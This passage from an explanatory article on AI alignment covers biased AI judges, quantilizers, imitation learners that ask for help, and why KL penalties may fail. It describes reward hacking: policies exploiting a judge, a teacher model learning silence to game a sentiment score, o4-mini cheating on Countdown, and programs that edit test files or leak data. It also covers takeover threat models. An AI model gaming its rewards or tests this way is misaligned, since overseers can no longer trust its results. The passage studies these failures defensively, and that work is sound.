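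Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt. Those 18 pairs are a small sample, but they are more relevant to training, where a judge nearly always compares answers to the same prompt. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same prompt, models pay too much attention to how closely each one addresses the question.

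The test may be unfair to both the researchers and the models. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used very few tokens and seemed to have no web search. The benchmark also uses the researchers' preferences as its answer key, so a model with better judgement would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. But nobody has shown that current models' disagreements with the researchers are improvements, so this possibility doesn't make those models suitable judges of such work.

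### Judges that prefer their own writing

If the judge and the policy are the same model, or closely related, the judge may favour the policy's answers because they resemble its own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

Other evidence suggests a judge's bias towards models like itself can be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family.

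A judge's preference for AI work can also be correct. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper on feedback for unpublished research papers. An AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews to those of well-paid experts in a large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors who compared the reviews blind.

Even a moderate bias in the judge can turn a loss into an apparent win. Suppose experts prefer a policy's answers to the references 38% of the time, which is log-odds of −0.5. If the judge's bias towards its own style adds 1 to the log-odds, the measured win rate is 62%. Training against this judge rewards the policy for answers more typical of that style, so the measured win rate can rise while quality stays the same or falls.

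Comparing the policy's answers with one another, as in Writing-Zero, removes part of this problem. Both answers come from the same model, so the judge's general preference for that model cancels out, although the judge may still favour whichever answer is more typical of the model. The full bias returns when the developer uses the same judge to test whether the policy's answers are better than its reference answers.

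### Checking a reported lead

To find out whether the judge's reported lead is real, a developer can ask experts to compare a random sample of the same pairs. Leaving out ties, write s for the share of the policy's real wins that the judge counts as wins, and f for the share of its real losses that the judge also counts as wins. Then

true win rate = (judge's win rate − f) / (s − f).

If the judge reports a 62% win rate, and the sample gives s = 0.80 and f = 0.50, the true win rate is 40%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the sample, and the estimate becomes very uncertain when s and f are close. The developer also has to remeasure s and f as the policy changes, because a judge calibrated on older answers may fail on new ones, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did.

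Some cheaper checks can reveal particular faults:

- Reverse the order of the two answers. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the text it saw first the higher score about 60% of the time.
- Have another model rewrite both answers in a common style without changing their content. If the policy's lead disappears, the judge was probably responding to style.
- Put a serious error into some of the policy's answers. A judge that still prefers them to the references isn't checking the content.
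- Score the answers with a judge from another model family that played no part in training. If only the training judge reports improvement, the policy has probably learned to exploit that judge.

Two AI judges can both favor long or confident answers, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than their agreement with experts. Where an outcome can be measured, such as whether a proposed training method works, running the experiment is safer than relying on either judge's prediction.

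## Reasons to keep a model close to its demonstrator

Training a model for ever higher scores can lead it to exploit the reward model's errors, so some researchers regard the demonstrator's level as a useful limit. Trustworthy people almost never do certain disastrous things, so a policy that does only what they might do should almost never do them either. This would protect against dangers that nobody thought to penalize in the reward.

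Paul Christiano, a critic of the idea, describes its appeal in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A "copycat" that predicts what its user would do, and then does it, won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano calls this an exceptionally simple and robust way to rule out failures.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formalized the idea in a 2016 paper, using the term "quantilizer". A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of answers, such as the answers a careful person would give. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies from the trusted distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring answer the person might ever give.

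Narrowing the choice to a fraction q makes any answer at most 1/q times as likely as before. Write P(y) for the quantilizer's probability of answer y, and h(y) for the harm that the answer does, which is never negative. Then

Σ P(y) h(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ d(y) h(y).

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If a person gives a disastrous answer one time in a million, the quantilizer gives it at most one time in 100,000, even if that answer scores highest. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the developer never considered.

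In the running example, the top tenth of the demonstrator's answers are all better answers, so a 0.1-quantilizer with accurate scores always gives an answer of quality 9. The cap also limits the damage from inaccurate scores. With the faulty reward model in the previous section and a weak KL penalty, a useless answer went from 0.01% of the strong model's answers to 79%. A 0.1-quantilizer that sampled from the strong model would give that answer 0.1% of the time, and mean quality would be 8.99.

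Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains when the guarantee is useful. Suppose an answer's score is never below its true value, and the demonstrator's answers lose k points on average through faults that the score doesn't reflect. A quantilizer's answers then lose at most k/q points on average through such faults. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer in the running example has a true average of at least 9 − 1 = 8, compared with 6.8 for the demonstrator. With q = 0.01, its answers would still all score 9, but the guarantee would fall to 9 − 10 = −1.

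The guarantee weakens if answers can have merits that the score doesn't measure. Hidden merits may then offset serious hidden faults in the demonstrator's average, and a quantilizer might keep the faults without the merits. If hidden merits can be worth up to one point, the guarantee at q = 0.1 drops from 8 to −1. Carey proves that if there is no limit on either hidden merits or hidden faults, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

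Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true measure than agents that maximised the flawed score, which did badly. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers had learned from a limited set of recordings and imitated the best of these only approximately.

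The risk also multiplies across repeated decisions. If a system quantilizes each of five steps at q = 0.1, a harmful combination of steps can become 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Treating the five steps as one choice limits the factor to 10, but the system then has to sample and score whole sequences. For a language model, that requires quantilizing complete answers or projects rather than single tokens.

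Keeping the best of N sampled answers imposes a similar limit, since an answer can be chosen at most N times as often as it would appear in a single draw. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the finding that a large N can select answers quite unlike the model's typical ones, with poor results. An earlier remedy kept the selection close to the model, whereas this paper lowers the score of answers whose reward is uncertain. Good answers of a familiar kind can then be chosen as often as their scores allow, but unfamiliar improvements are penalized along with answers that exploit flaws in the reward.

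### An imitator that asks for help

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution to sample from, but in practice a developer has only records of what trusted people did. Several models of those people may fit the records equally well but predict different behaviour in a new situation.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for this problem. It keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far. At each step it does the following:

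1. It selects the candidates with substantial weight. A parameter α sets the cutoff, and a smaller α keeps more of them.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any selected candidate assigns to it.
3. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and it uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose that two candidate models of a customer service worker survive:

| | Refund | Refuse | Delete the account | Ask the worker |
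|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | |
| Candidate B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | |
| Imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The imitator never deletes the account on its own, because one plausible model of the demonstrator rules that out. More generally, if the true model of the demonstrator is among those selected, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Asking the demonstrator adds some risk, since the demonstrator might choose the harmful action, but the total risk in any one step is at most twice the demonstrator's.

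Over many steps these small excesses can multiply, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have to show that the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often. They prove that the expected sum of the cubes of its query probabilities is finite. They use this to bound the probability of any bad event over a fixed number of steps, and the bound approaches zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator.

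The bound approaches zero extremely slowly. In the researchers' toy example, an imitator learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If the candidates start with equal weights, the bound over the example's 32,768 steps is informative only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about e^(−6×10¹⁹). The simulation is more encouraging. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

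The proofs also assume that the true demonstrator is on the list of candidates, that α is small compared with the demonstrator's initial weight, and that the demonstrator is always available to answer. The bound on bad events also requires that an action have the same effect whoever chooses it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that no computational model will match a real person exactly, so the first assumption is the hardest to meet.

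### Why a KL penalty may not keep behaviour safe

The KL penalty used in most language-model training looks like a safeguard of this kind, because it discourages the model from moving away from a starting model that imitates people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty can fail even when those people are entirely trustworthy.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ imitator) small, but together these don't limit how far the policy is from the person. Suppose a person would never take some harmful action and the imitator takes it with probability 0.001. The imitator is an excellent copy, since KL(person ‖ imitator) is only 0.001. But a policy that always takes the harmful action incurs a penalty of only log 1,000, or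 6.9, before multiplying by β, even though KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite.

New situations make this worse. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible model of the person, giving shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts the person well, another makes identical predictions until some new event occurs, then outputs whatever actions earn the most reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so if the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. Reinforcement learning can find and adopt this behaviour with a total divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues.

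More data from the demonstrator helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem also assumes that near-maximum reward is dangerous and that the learner can find a way to achieve it.

One experiment used a language model, Mixtral, in a simulated conversation. The policy played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive a sentiment program rated the student's replies. Instead of a penalty, each conversation had a fixed budget of KL divergence from Mixtral. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the program scored as neutral, giving a steady reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral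 itself predicted more silence.

With a budget of 10, the teacher was less consistently silent. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it still preferred the untrained model's teaching to this policy's 85% of the time, and to the other policy's 89% of the time. A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the imitator would show in about one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence.

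The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can switch to simple behaviour that people would rarely show while staying close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that behaviour with near-maximal reward is usually simple. Actual training may constrain the policy less than the experiment did. *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, describes replacing the frozen copy every 400 steps, which restarts the distance count each time and so sets no limit on the total distance.

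Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty relative to the imitator that asks for help. Because its probabilities are never higher than the person's (if the true model is among those selected), any policy within a given limit relative to the imitator is also within that limit relative to the person. But sometimes no action fits the limit, and the policy has to stop and ask. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues consider using a group of models that check one another, but are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible.

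### Christiano's case against mimicry

Christiano's main complaint is that a machine often can't imitate a person exactly, and that its closest imitation may be useless. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does.

By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time. The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that ever does so has an infinite divergence from the person, while one that always knocks the blocks over has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. A judge would also immediately recognise slow stacking as the robot's work. A strict rule against doing anything the person wouldn't do forbids what the user wants, because the person never does it.

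In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests having the person adapt to the machine. Hugh, the person, always completes the task but tries to act like Arthur, the machine. Arthur tries to act like Hugh, and Eva, a judge, tries to tell them apart. If the task is stacking blocks, Hugh would learn to stack them slowly, so that Arthur could copy a success instead of a failure. Only Hugh aims at results in the world, so Christiano thinks this scheme is much less likely to produce a carefully engineered catastrophe than rewarding the machine for outcomes.

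The scheme works only for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can both do in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to cross the room under this scheme, even though each can cross it in his own way. Likewise, the scheme can't teach a machine to surpass people by a method no person can use.

Christiano is less worried that the demonstrator's ability limits the model. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* concedes that direct imitation never beats the expert and reproduces the expert's measurable quirks. But the model could imitate an expert who has AI help, as in iterated amplification, and such an expert could perform far beyond unaided human level.

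### Whether imitation is safe in rare situations

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend training a model to imitate people without any reward for outcomes. They observe that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person, and advanced training should produce good imitations.

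This is consistent with the argument about KL penalties. An ideal imitator seldom behaves strangely because it gives strange behaviour a small probability, but reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns reward and makes it common, even when it is strange.

Critics object that nobody has ever had the chance to take control of humanity, so the historical record reflects people's lack of opportunity as much as their restraint. Some people would surely abuse such power. A defender can answer that a model with human abilities wouldn't have such power either, but that answer becomes weaker if AI-assisted demonstrators raise the model's abilities far above a person's. Errors in imitation can also accumulate over rounds of amplification, so a guarantee for one round is weaker over a long series.

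Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments from other critics, who worry about what goes on inside a very good predictor. One, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that accurate prediction may require a component that decides what to think about, and that this component might seek control of the world to make its predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever had visible effects inside the computation, so the simplest model of those effects leaves out the outside world, and the component has no reason to think it can influence that world. This reply rests on which model is simpler, and a trained network might not favour the simpler one. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda present asking for help as a more direct protection, since a prediction corrupted by such a component would differ from those of other plausible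 models.

Imitation also copies ordinary faults, such as the cheating in o4-mini's Countdown demonstrations. Even rare faults matter at a model's scale. A person who gives a dangerous answer once in 100 million attempts will probably never give one in a whole career, but a model with the same rate that writes a billion answers a day will give about ten every day.

### How much capability the limit costs

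The usual objection to close imitation is that a model kept near its demonstrators will perform worse than less cautious systems. Developers who want the best performance will then choose those systems, and the safeguard won't protect anyone from them. Some critics also suspect that human-level AI will need reinforcement learning, in which case a rule against it would also rule out building such AI.

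Cohen and colleagues largely concede that staying close to the demonstrator limits performance. They write that their method has no roadmap to "A+ performance", though they think it could reach "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe.

The more rarely the demonstrator gives the answer the developer wants, the more samples a quantilizer needs to produce it reliably, and the more harm it could cause. In the running example, q = 0.1 is enough to produce a 9 every time. If the demonstrator also gives an answer of quality 10 once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer needs q = 0.0001 to give that answer every time. This takes about 10,000 samples per answer, and expected harm could be up to 10,000 times the demonstrator's. A quantilizer cannot give an answer that no demonstrator would ever give, whatever the value of q.

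A method's inability to reward answers better than its references matters little where a person's best work, produced reliably, would be good enough. But it matters a great deal in mathematics or science, where the aim is often an answer that nobody has found. Those fields also often have sound verifiers, which make pursuing high scores less dangerous.

### Limiting conduct but not task quality

A developer may need to limit only a model's conduct, not the quality of its work. Most of the feared catastrophes involve conduct, such as deceiving a user, disabling a safeguard or taking control of a computer, while most of the wanted improvements are in quality. MIRI describes a version of Taylor's proposal, "targeted-impact" quantilization, that limits the system's impact only within a chosen domain. Christiano's similar aim is for a machine to play a video game as well as possible without doing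 anything a person wouldn't.

Suppose a program reduces each answer to a short description c of its conduct, such as which files it changed and whom it contacted. The developer could then require

P(c) ≤ d(c)/q

for every description, and let the reward choose freely among answers with the same description. If programmers edit the test file in one task out of 1,000, a policy with q = 0.1 may do so in at most one out of 100. Among programs that leave the tests alone, it can always choose the fastest, even one that no programmer would have written.

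The protection covers only what the description records. If the description omits network connections, a program that secretly sends private data elsewhere counts as ordinary conduct, and could become the policy's usual answer if it scored well. A fuller description leaves fewer such gaps but also excludes more good answers, because an unusual solution is more likely to differ from the demonstrator's in some recorded way.

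VARL's Countdown experiment comes closest to testing this approach. Adding a judge to the verifier almost eliminated cheating, but the judge read whole answers, so the experiment didn't test a limit on conduct alone.

The separation should work best where quality has little to do with what makes the system dangerous. A faster sorting program, for example, is no more threatening than a slow one. Quality and danger are harder to separate in an unusually persuasive message or an unusually effective plan for acquiring money, because the quality that earns the reward could also do the harm. For such work, a developer could restrict the model to what trusted people might do and have it ask them when plausible models of their behaviour make different predictions, though this would rule out some better answers.
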